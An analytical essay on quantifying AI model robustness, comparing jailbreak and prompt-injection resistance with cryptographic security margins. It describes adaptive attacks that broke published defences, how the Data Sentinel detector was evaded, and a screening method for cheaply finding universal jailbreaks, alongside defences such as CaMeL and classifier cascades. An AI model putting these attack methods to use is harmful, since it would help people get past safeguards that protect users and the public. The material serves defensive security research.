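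Training on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search raised it to 96 per cent. Even a rate of zero on the fixed template is weak evidence of robustness. The template never worked against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, yet the search succeeded in 75 per cent of the scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. The researchers believe that a larger budget would raise the success rate.

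More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, the search broke 69 per cent within 800 queries, while the contestants collectively broke all 29. Among contestants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75 per cent.

The contest included Gemini 2.5 Flash both with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens and without thinking, although none of the 12 defences was longer reasoning. In the five scenarios where the model had no added defence, attack attempts succeeded more often with thinking in three and less often in two. The average success rate was 7.7 per cent with thinking and 9.6 per cent without, a security gain of about a third of a bit. That gain depends on one scenario, where the rate fell from 28.8 to 10.7 per cent. Without that scenario, the average would have been higher with thinking. These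 figures are rough, because contestants varied in skill and could watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, but they show no large benefit against adaptive attackers.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence works and did not look for the most efficient attack, so their query counts are upper bounds on the work factor. The researchers also distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defence that takes an attacker a day on a GPU cluster to break. A company that only wants attacks to cost more than they are worth might accept the second kind if it could be sure that no cheaper attack existed. Cryptographers get much of that assurance from reductions.

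### What a reduction supplies

A reduction is a proof that turns any successful attack into a method for solving another problem. Bellare and colleagues' proof, for example, turns any successful attack on CBC into an attack on its underlying cipher. A reduction therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do.

Such a proof needs an exact definition of a successful attack. In an encryption game, including the chosen-ciphertext version, the attacker wins by correctly guessing a coin toss. Jailbreaks have no such definition, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool the classifiers that researchers use to judge whether an attack succeeded.

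Prompt injection is easier to define. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys text from outsiders. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also have learned about the user's data from the reference agent.

Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, because an ordinary request would have worked too. But an injected instruction to include a password reset code counts as a break, because the reference agent would never send one. The definition is precise enough for Dongol to prove theorems about it and check them with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof.

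Encryption also depends on a secret key, but an attacker can jailbreak a model without learning any secret, even if the developer keeps the weights confidential.

Some defences add a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, gives a detector model a secret key along with the incoming text, and asks it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past this check in every case without needing the key. They found text that diverted the main model from its task but still let the detector repeat the key. A secret protects a system only if attackers cannot succeed without it, and Data Sentinel has no proof that they cannot.

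MELON partly relies on attackers not knowing how it works. When it protected the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when attackers had no information about the defence and 95 per cent when they had full knowledge of it.

A reduction also needs a hardness assumption. For RSA, this is roughly that nobody can efficiently factor the product of two large random primes. Anyone can generate new instances at any size, so researchers can solve small ones, measure the work and extrapolate to larger ones. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be an assumption that making a particular model break a particular rule after *d* tokens of reasoning takes at least *W*(*d*) operations. That assumes what the company wants to find out. It also covers only one model, and a new jailbreak may refute it.

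### AES has no such proof either

Much the same is true of AES. No reduction connects it to an older problem such as factoring, so cryptographers assume that AES itself is hard to break. Jian Guo, who has spent 15 years studying attacks on ciphers, says in NTU's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom* that nobody can prove AES absolutely secure. People trust it because researchers keep looking for weaknesses and have not found a fatal one.

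Partial proofs exist for AES. NTT Research's *Upgrade 2021* summarises a talk by the cryptographer Tessaro, who presented bounds on how close AES output comes to random after a given number of rounds. Such bounds can rule out known classes of attack, but a new kind of attack might still work.

Failed attacks on AES are much better evidence of security than failed attacks on a language model. Still, a security margin can be meaningful without a security reduction. Cryptographers trust AES because attacks on it have failed, and surviving enough testing might be good enough for a language model too.

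AES has been the same public target for 25 years. NIST accepted 15 candidate ciphers in 1998, asked researchers to analyse them, and narrowed the field to five before proposing the one now known as AES (NIST, 2001). When the cipher was more than five years old, the survey *The Cryptanalysis of the AES* found few advances in attacking it since standardisation, despite many researchers' efforts. The most effective attack on versions with fewer rounds was still one that predated the standard.

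Leading language models are usually replaced within a year, and a failed attack on one model is only weak evidence that its successor is robust. A developer could freeze an open-weight model and invite anyone to attack it for 20 years, but by then few people would want to use it.

Cryptographers also learn from attacks that only partly succeed. Attacks on AES-128 have reached seven of its ten rounds, and each further round has been far harder to break, so an attack on eight would probably still leave users years to respond. Some systems, such as SIKE, are broken without this kind of warning.

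A developer who studied attacks on a model with a short reasoning budget, somewhat as cryptographers study attacks on a cipher with fewer rounds, would get little warning of attacks that work at larger budgets and would sometimes be misled. An attack that works at a small budget may already work at a large one, as some prompts did in OpenAI's test with human attackers, and longer reasoning makes some models easier to attack.

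Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and can at most fail to break it after a serious effort. People have tried to break full AES since the 1990s without coming close, but attempts to break language models usually succeed, often within a few hundred queries. None of the 12 defences withstood a serious effort to break them.

### Randomised smoothing

Some defences for image classifiers come with a guarantee that holds against every attacker, even one with unlimited computation. One is randomised smoothing, which uses inference compute because it runs the classifier many times on each image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best guarantee the method allows in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method works in three steps.

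1. Make *n* copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy and return the most common answer.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower bound *p* on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this answer.

If *p* is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ^(−1)(*p*)

can alter the majority answer. Φ^(−1) is the inverse normal function, which gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve reaches before a share *p* of it lies below. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With a pixel's full range counted as 1, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

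The formula comes from the worst case. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the most fragile classifier consistent with the votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of size s reduces the share of votes from *p* to Φ(Φ^(−1)(*p*) − s/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share reaches one half when s equals σ × Φ^(−1)(*p*), which is the certified radius.

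More copies allow a larger radius, but there is a ceiling. Suppose all *n* copies get the same answer, which is the best possible result. If the true share were *p*, this would happen with probability *p*^*n*. A defender who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error can rule out only the shares for which *p*^*n* is below 0.001. The lower bound is therefore 0.001^(1/*n*), and the largest radius the defender can certify is

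R = σ × Φ^(−1)(0.001^(1/*n*)).

Certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds with 100,000 copies. The other times in the table are scaled proportionally from this figure.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on the share | Largest certified radius | Time per image |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
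| 10,000,000 | 0.99999931 | 4.83σ | 3 hours |

The first hundredfold increase in computation adds 1.35σ to the certified radius R, and the next adds only 1.02σ. The share of copies that might disagree is at most about 6.9/*n*, while the tail of a bell curve shrinks much faster, roughly as e^(−R²/2σ²). Setting the two equal shows that R grows roughly as the square root of log *n*. Doubling the radius that 1,000 copies can certify would take about 16,000 times as many copies.

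Even this overstates the benefit of the extra computation, because the true radius depends on the underlying classifier and on σ, and more copies only let the defender prove more of it. A larger σ can increase the true radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. With σ at 0.25, the ImageNet classifier classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and was certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent. With σ at 1, it classified 44 per cent correctly, and was certifiably correct within a radius of 3 for only 12 per cent.

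This kind of guarantee does not produce a work factor. No amount of computation will find an attack inside the radius, but an attack just outside it might be trivial. The guarantee also assumes the attacker makes only a small change to a legitimate input, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt.

### A defence that attacks its own inputs

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ask whether attacking a classifier is fundamentally easier than defending it. The attacker has to find an input within distance ε of the original that the classifier answers differently. For networks built from ReLUs, a simple and common component, this problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case.

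Training a robust classifier means finding parameters for which every nearby input gets the same answer. Even checking a proposed solution is hard, because it means showing that no attack exists. The problem is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that theorists believe contains harder problems than NP does. Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training is among the hardest problems in this class, even for a single input, and suggest that this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences.

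Computation at inference can reverse the attacker's advantage. Counter-Attack runs an attack on every input and flags the input if it finds another within ε that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat by less than ε so that the classifier answers "dog". The original photograph is within ε of the altered one and gets a different answer, so the check is bound to flag the altered one.

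To get past the check, the attacker has to move the input by more than ε and find a misclassified input whose nearby inputs all get the same wrong answer. The attacker now has to solve the Σ₂ᵖ problem, while the defender has to solve the NP problem.

The result assumes that the two classes differ, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that distance is a good measure of how much an attacker has altered an input, and that a person or a slower system can handle the flagged inputs. The full guarantee requires an exact attack, which finds a nearby alteration whenever one exists, and exact attacks require a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi used networks with at most about 80,000 parameters, and their main experiment took about one processor-core hour for each combination of image and network. Faster, approximate attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest alteration by only 2 to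 5 per cent on average, but a defender who relies on them can miss an alteration and loses the guarantee.

Worst-case hardness is also a weak basis for security. A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its instances are hard, whereas cryptographers need nearly every instance to be hard because users draw their keys at random. The proof uses networks built to compute arbitrary logical formulas, and the networks people train may be much easier to attack. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker can change the input by much more than ε. Their theorem shows that the attacker's usual advantage is not inevitable, but it can't be converted into bits of security.

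### Computing after the question arrives

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give a more direct result in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proving that extra computation at inference can provide robustness that no fixed model of limited size can. They construct a task in which the defender may use about S computational steps for training. Any fixed model that uses far fewer than √S steps per answer has a weakness that an attacker can find, but a defender who uses roughly √S steps after seeing the question withstands every attacker limited to about S steps.

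Each question in this task is a stage in a long calculation that nobody can speed up by working in parallel. For stage ℓ, a correct answer is any valid stage at least √ℓ steps later. In half of the questions, the stage is encrypted.

An attacker who has the fixed model can feed its answers back to it as new questions. Each correct answer advances the calculation, until the next stage is beyond what the training computation could have reached and the model fails. The attacker then asks that question in encrypted form, so that it looks like any other. A defender who can compute after the question arrives avoids this failure by continuing the calculation for about √S more steps, without decrypting the question.

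Ignoring smaller factors, a defender who does a million steps per answer could withstand an attacker who does a trillion. If only the work per answer counts, the attack budget a defender can withstand grows as the square of that work, as in Merkle's puzzles. But the defender's training computation still has to keep pace with the attacker's whole budget.

The researchers present this as formal evidence for the effect that Zaremba and colleagues measured, but it is evidence only that such an effect is possible. The task exists only for the proof, which assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, and the defender answers without using the trained model. Gluch and colleagues say that the theorem therefore describes a separate computation rather than a model that reasons for longer.

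Results with image classifiers were less encouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite 2022 tests in which Croce and others evaluated defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attack, none of these improved on fixed defences, and all of them increased the compute needed for inference.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

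### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Designers can also assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and restrict what the system can do when that happens. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, does this for agents that read untrusted material. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

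Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed the address. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, so a policy can stop the agent from sending a confidential report there. This protection doesn't depend on whether the model that read the notes treated them as true, so reasoning for another million tokens would not strengthen it.

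Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. It completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. This extra computation does not have to grow with the attacker's resources, so a company can budget for it.

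Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. In those scenarios, the agent can settle its plan before it reads anything the attacker wrote. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

Dongol proves that a simple version of this approach prevents an injection from leaking anything that the reference agent would not. The system must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem covers any model in which each injected instruction causes a single tool call, provided that the times at which the model follows these instructions do not depend on secrets or on the system's responses.

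The protection depends on when the ability to send messages is withdrawn. Suppose an agent reads an attacker's email, then gives up that ability, and only then looks up a secret. Before the agent gives it up, the email can still make it send private data that was already in its memory. The protection also limits what the agent can do, since it can no longer reply to the email it has just read.

Information can also leak indirectly. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of every message her agent sends. An attacker who can see when a message arrives may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text, because an injected call can send the same message one step early. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers found side channels in their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python,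 and that features of the language make it hard to guarantee where information will flow.

Developers have mostly tested these systems against fixed collections of attacks, the same method that made the 12 broken defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one handwritten adaptive attack, used a small open-weight model, and left a stronger automated attack for future work.

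Dongol's theorems do not cover agents that choose each step as they go, or injections that do damage without leaking anything, such as by deleting a file. Designs of this kind also do not prevent jailbreaks, because they trust the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model can also write forbidden advice without calling any tool, which leaves the interpreter nothing to block.

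## Drawing up a robustness budget from measured attack costs

A company that wants to budget for robustness needs to know what the cheapest known attack costs today, how fast that cost is falling, how long the protection has to last, and how much additional protection would cost. Testers now publish figures for the first, in hours and dollars. The other three take a lot of guesswork, but even rough estimates show which parts of the budget are realistic.

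### Hours to a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on most harmful requests in some area. The effort needed to find one is the most useful to measure, because someone who has one can reuse it with almost no extra work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, which took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas.

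That is about a 40-fold increase, or a little over five bits. Turning on thinking in a single model added about one bit in most cases. AISI attributes the increase to layers of protection that companies have added, including safety training, monitoring models and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. One of these layers, deliberative alignment, relies on reasoning, so longer reasoning may have contributed. General capability seemed to help little, as it explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models.

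The time an attack takes depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The hours may no longer be rising. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was probably the same test in which AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that spring. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

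If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, 10 minutes costs $33 and seven hours costs $1,400. These prices are for people who have broken many models before and have their own tools. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, but they can also wait for an expert to publish an attack.

### What a search costs in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the price of an automated search for jailbreaks. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates, which they tried on four leading models in July 2026. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

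Their estimate assumes an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on 103 to be reasonably sure that they are reliable. If a tenth of the candidates survive the first check, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries instead of 103. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is roughly

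price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success,

with a correction for candidates that are near-copies of each other.

By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in every domain except biology. The search found none in biology for either model, and none in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these cases, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost of $14,200, with 95 per cent confidence. They reason that if none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so a search would need more than 330 candidates on average.

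The bound applies only to this kind of search. The researchers left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which they expect to be more expensive but more effective against the best-defended models. Someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

The margin also depends on the attacker's skill. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 of them were universal for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. The success rate per candidate was 12 times as high, which takes 3.6 bits off the margin. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 26 times as high, or 4.7 bits.

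How the cost is calculated matters just as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, apparently by dividing the cost of the search by the number of jailbreaks it found. The attacker described above would pay $206, and one who skipped the first check would pay $954. The highest of these figures is about 40 times the lowest, though all three come from the same experiment. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the method is much better for comparing models than for setting a budget.

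Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ran at their highest reasoning setting. The researchers believe that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but they did not vary the setting, so their results don't show how much reasoning contributed to the $102 and $307 attack costs. Even at the highest setting, almost anyone could afford either attack.

### Checking suspicious traffic twice

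Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate models that check for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor and reports that the first version increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

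The new system monitors every conversation with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model already produces. The researchers calculate that, for a mid-sized open-weight model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system sends the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of conversations to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. This classifier reads the answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to get answers in a code that looks harmless by itself. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block the answer.

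Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Queries | High-risk flaws | Queries per flaw | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
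| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 per cent is a share of the computation the older system used. If that system still added 23 per cent to the model's own computation, the new one adds less than 1 per cent. Between the first row and the last, the defender's extra computation fell by a factor of almost 30, while the number of queries per flaw rose by a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 bits. An elasticity can't describe this change, because the improvement came from a better design and not from using more computation on the old one.

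The 1.9-bit figure is uncertain, though. If the two systems were equally robust, a test of this size would find at most one flaw in the newer system about 15 per cent of the time.

The hours are even harder to interpret. The red team spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the person who found the flaw spent 30. At $200 an hour, finding the flaw cost $347,000 if we count the whole team's hours, or $6,000 if we count only that person's. The larger figure is a better guide to what an attacker should expect to spend, since most people who spent 30 hours found nothing. But it is based on a single success. If people find flaws at a constant rate, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours per flaw, a range of almost eight bits.

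Paid participants are also not the strongest attackers. None of them found a jailbreak that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so computation may increasingly replace expert hours.

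A company could use the same two-stage design for reasoning. In the earlier example, 10,000 extra tokens on each of ten million daily requests cost $1 million a day. Using those extra tokens on only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of requests would cost $55,000 a day. Or the company could keep spending $1 million a day and give those requests 18 times as many extra tokens. That would add less than one bit at the elasticity of 0.19 calculated earlier for planted instructions.

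### From attack effort to risk

A company that knows a jailbreak takes 30 hours still has to determine whether that is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold, converts attack effort into expected harm per year.

1. A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each member has obtained after a given time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this to the total.
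2. Experts estimate how many people a year will attempt the harm, how long they will persist, and how their chance of success would grow with time if the model had no safeguards.
3. The developer adds the time spent on evasion. If someone can make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to get past the safeguards for all r requests, and the chance of success at the end is the same.
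4. The expected harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage from each success. The developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the model.

Suppose a harmful project needs 200 answers and an unprotected model would supply ten a day, so the project takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, the project takes 120 days. If 10 per cent of those who start would persist for 20 days but only 1 per cent for 120, the safeguards reduce the number who finish by a factor of ten. If someone can instead find a universal jailbreak in five days and then use it freely, the project takes 25 days and the safeguards lose most of their protective effect.

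By this method, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if its work factor is far too low for cryptography. It only has to make an attack more trouble than the likely attackers will put up with, and a few weeks of work may be enough to deter many people.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Only the evasion times come from attacks on the safeguards, and much of the rest is expert judgement. The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000 and harms that take weeks of work. It would not work for a harm that someone could cause with a handful of answers, because the developer would have no time to react.

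### How fast attackers gain

Lenstra and Verheul had decades of data on the price of computing power, but the comparable evidence for language models covers months. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June 2026, that its GPT-5.6 Terra model is competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. AISI had tested GPT-5.5 by early May. A single price cut does not establish a yearly rate. After a year, an attacker's money would go twice as far if prices halved annually and 64 times as far if they halved every two months.

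Attackers also gain from better tools. In two weeks of concentrated experiments, AISI improved the software around a model it was testing on cyber tasks. The unchanged model then reached the same score with 13 per cent of the tokens.

The models are also improving. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in its trends report that the length of the cyber tasks they can complete doubles about every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. By May 2026 the institute was reporting a doubling every few months.

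Setting the budget requires knowing how fast the cost of breaking a fixed model falls, and none of these figures measures that. Researchers could measure it by keeping a copy of one model and attacking it every few months with the best tools then available. Until someone does that over several years, any growth rate in the budget is an assumption.

### A five-year budget

The key-length method multiplies what an attacker can spend today by the expected growth over the whole period:

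required work factor = attacker's budget × (yearly growth)^(years).

If the attacker has $10,000 and the attacking power this buys grows tenfold a year through cheaper computation, better tools and better models, it will grow by a factor of 100,000 over five years. An attack would then have to cost $1 billion at today's prices to stay out of reach until the end of 2031. The base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is 16.6, so the company would need about 17 bits more than it needs to stop the same attacker today.

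| Defence | Elasticity | What 17 more bits require |
|---|---:|---|
| Longer key in a good cipher | about 250 | 17 more key bits |
| Longer reasoning, if each doubling doubled the attacker's cost | 1 | about 17 doublings of compute |
| Longer reasoning, at the rate measured for planted instructions | 0.19 | about 88 doublings of compute |

Suppose the model now uses 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, which cost one cent at $10 per million. With an elasticity of 1, the company would need 100 million tokens per answer, which would cost $1,000. With an elasticity of 0.19, it would need more than 10^29 tokens, which nobody could generate.

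Cheaper computation helps the defender too. If prices halve every year, in 2031 the company can buy 32 times as many tokens for the same money, and the $1,000 answer costs about $31. At an elasticity of 0.19, cheaper tokens would cover only five of the 88 doublings.

If the exponential curve is right, which fits the planted-instruction results equally well, a company would need only about 190,000 extra tokens per answer, at a cost of $1.90. It could find out which curve is more accurate by testing several more reasoning lengths, with attacks adapted to each.

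### Until the next patch

A five-year horizon makes sense for the hospital's encrypted records because an eavesdropper can store them and wait. An attacker gains nothing by storing a refusal, and if they retry the prompt later, the developer may have changed the model. A refusal therefore has to hold only until the next update, which makes the allowance for growth much smaller. This table uses the same tenfold annual growth and elasticity of 0.19.

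| Time until the next update | Growth in attacking power | Extra bits | Rise in reasoning tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One month | 1.2 times | 0.3 | 2.8 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 0.8 | 21 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.3 | 200,000 times |

With monthly updates, the increase in tokens is affordable for many uses. But it only offsets attackers' progress until the next update, which then has to make up for that progress. The improvement has to come mainly from better training and better classifiers, because adding tokens every month would soon lead back to the impossible totals.

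The evidence that updates can keep up is encouraging but limited. Expert time rose 40-fold in six months between the two systems AISI compared, whereas tenfold yearly growth would require about a threefold rise. However, these were different systems and may have come from different companies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a gain of 2.3 bits on those tests. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests to check that they have not started working again.

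Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a company can respond under pressure. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted access soon afterwards because of a cyber jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July. CybersecAsia reports that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic says its updated classifier blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through with a success rate just under 1 per cent, and a modified jailbreak might succeed more often.

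Clymer and colleagues simulated how long a developer has to respond to a jailbreak. In their example, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the yearly risk takes three months to pass the threshold because harmful projects take time. A developer who can fix the model or restrict access within one month is fast enough. Their imagined developer also retrains on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them.

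The operator of a hosted model can also limit attempts, as a website does with password guesses. Suppose an attacker needs 198,000 queries to find a flaw, as in the test of Anthropic's final system, and the operator closes an account after ten suspicious queries. If every query looks suspicious, the attacker needs almost 20,000 accounts. At $5 for each false identity, they would cost about $100,000, probably more than the computation. Attackers can reduce this cost by practising on another model, or by splitting the attempts among many people who share what works. OpenAI makes its models more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, which raises the cost for suspected attackers without affecting everyone else.

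Developers can look for attacks before anyone else has access. OpenAI spent several weeks before the launch trying to break GPT-5.6 Sol and strengthening its defences. Attackers could no longer use the jailbreaks the company found and fixed, although the later universal jailbreak shows that the search was incomplete.

### Where patches and spending run out

None of this protects an open-weight model after its release. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse, switch off any monitoring models, and test attacks without limits or bans. The developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers, so the protection must last as long as anyone wants to use the model. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but warned that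 an attacker might undo it with further training.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models are useful. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Someone who cannot get hacking help from the best closed model may only have to wait half a year for an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI describes the value of safeguards as an "adaptation buffer", time in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. If that buffer lasts seven months, there is little reason to budget for five years of resistance to a jailbreak.

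In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker who wants a particular user's emails has to deceive the model that reads them, and can't get them by attacking a weaker model elsewhere.

False refusals limit how strict a company can be. On ten million requests a day, refusing 0.05 per cent means 5,000 refusals, and refusing 0.38 per cent means 38,000. Some will be of attackers, but others will be of chemistry students or security engineers with legitimate questions. A lower threshold for blocking stops more attacks but also blocks more of these legitimate questions. Better training can improve both at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

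The delay users will accept limits how long a model can reason. If it generates 100 tokens a second, the 21-fold increase in the table raises reasoning time from 10 seconds to three and a half minutes. A programmer who has left an agent to work overnight might not notice the wait, but someone asking a chatbot for a recipe would go elsewhere.

### A statement that someone could use

FAR.AI's results suggest that in July 2026, an attacker using its toolkit through the ordinary programming interface would have spent about $206 on average to find a jailbreak that worked on at least 75 per cent of its cyber requests to Grok 4.5 at high reasoning effort. This claim is fairly precise because it specifies the threat model: the attacker's access and tools, the goal, the success rate and the model's settings. The price would mean little without these details, since the same model can take five hours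 to break for one purpose and 10 minutes for another.

The $206 is not the price of the cheapest known attack, because the expert's choices worked 12 times as often as random ones. A budget should use the lowest price anyone has achieved, including with attacks that adapt to the target. That price should cover both the computation and the hours of skilled work. If nobody has succeeded, the statement should include how much effort went into trying.

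The compute estimate for an attack also needs a confidence interval, with an explanation of what the interval covers. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 22.8 ± 1.6 trillion FLOPs for the disguise attack on the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested. That is only about a tenth of a bit either way, but it reflects variation between repeated runs of the same attack and doesn't account for a better one. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that their fitted curves are specific to a particular set of requests, and that a different set could change every forecast.

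The margin and the assumed growth rate of attacking power determine the expiry date. If the cheapest known attack costs four times what the attacker can afford, and attacking power grows tenfold a year, the margin lasts a little over seven months. At threefold growth, it lasts about 15 months. The statement should give the rate so that a reader who expects faster progress can calculate an earlier date.

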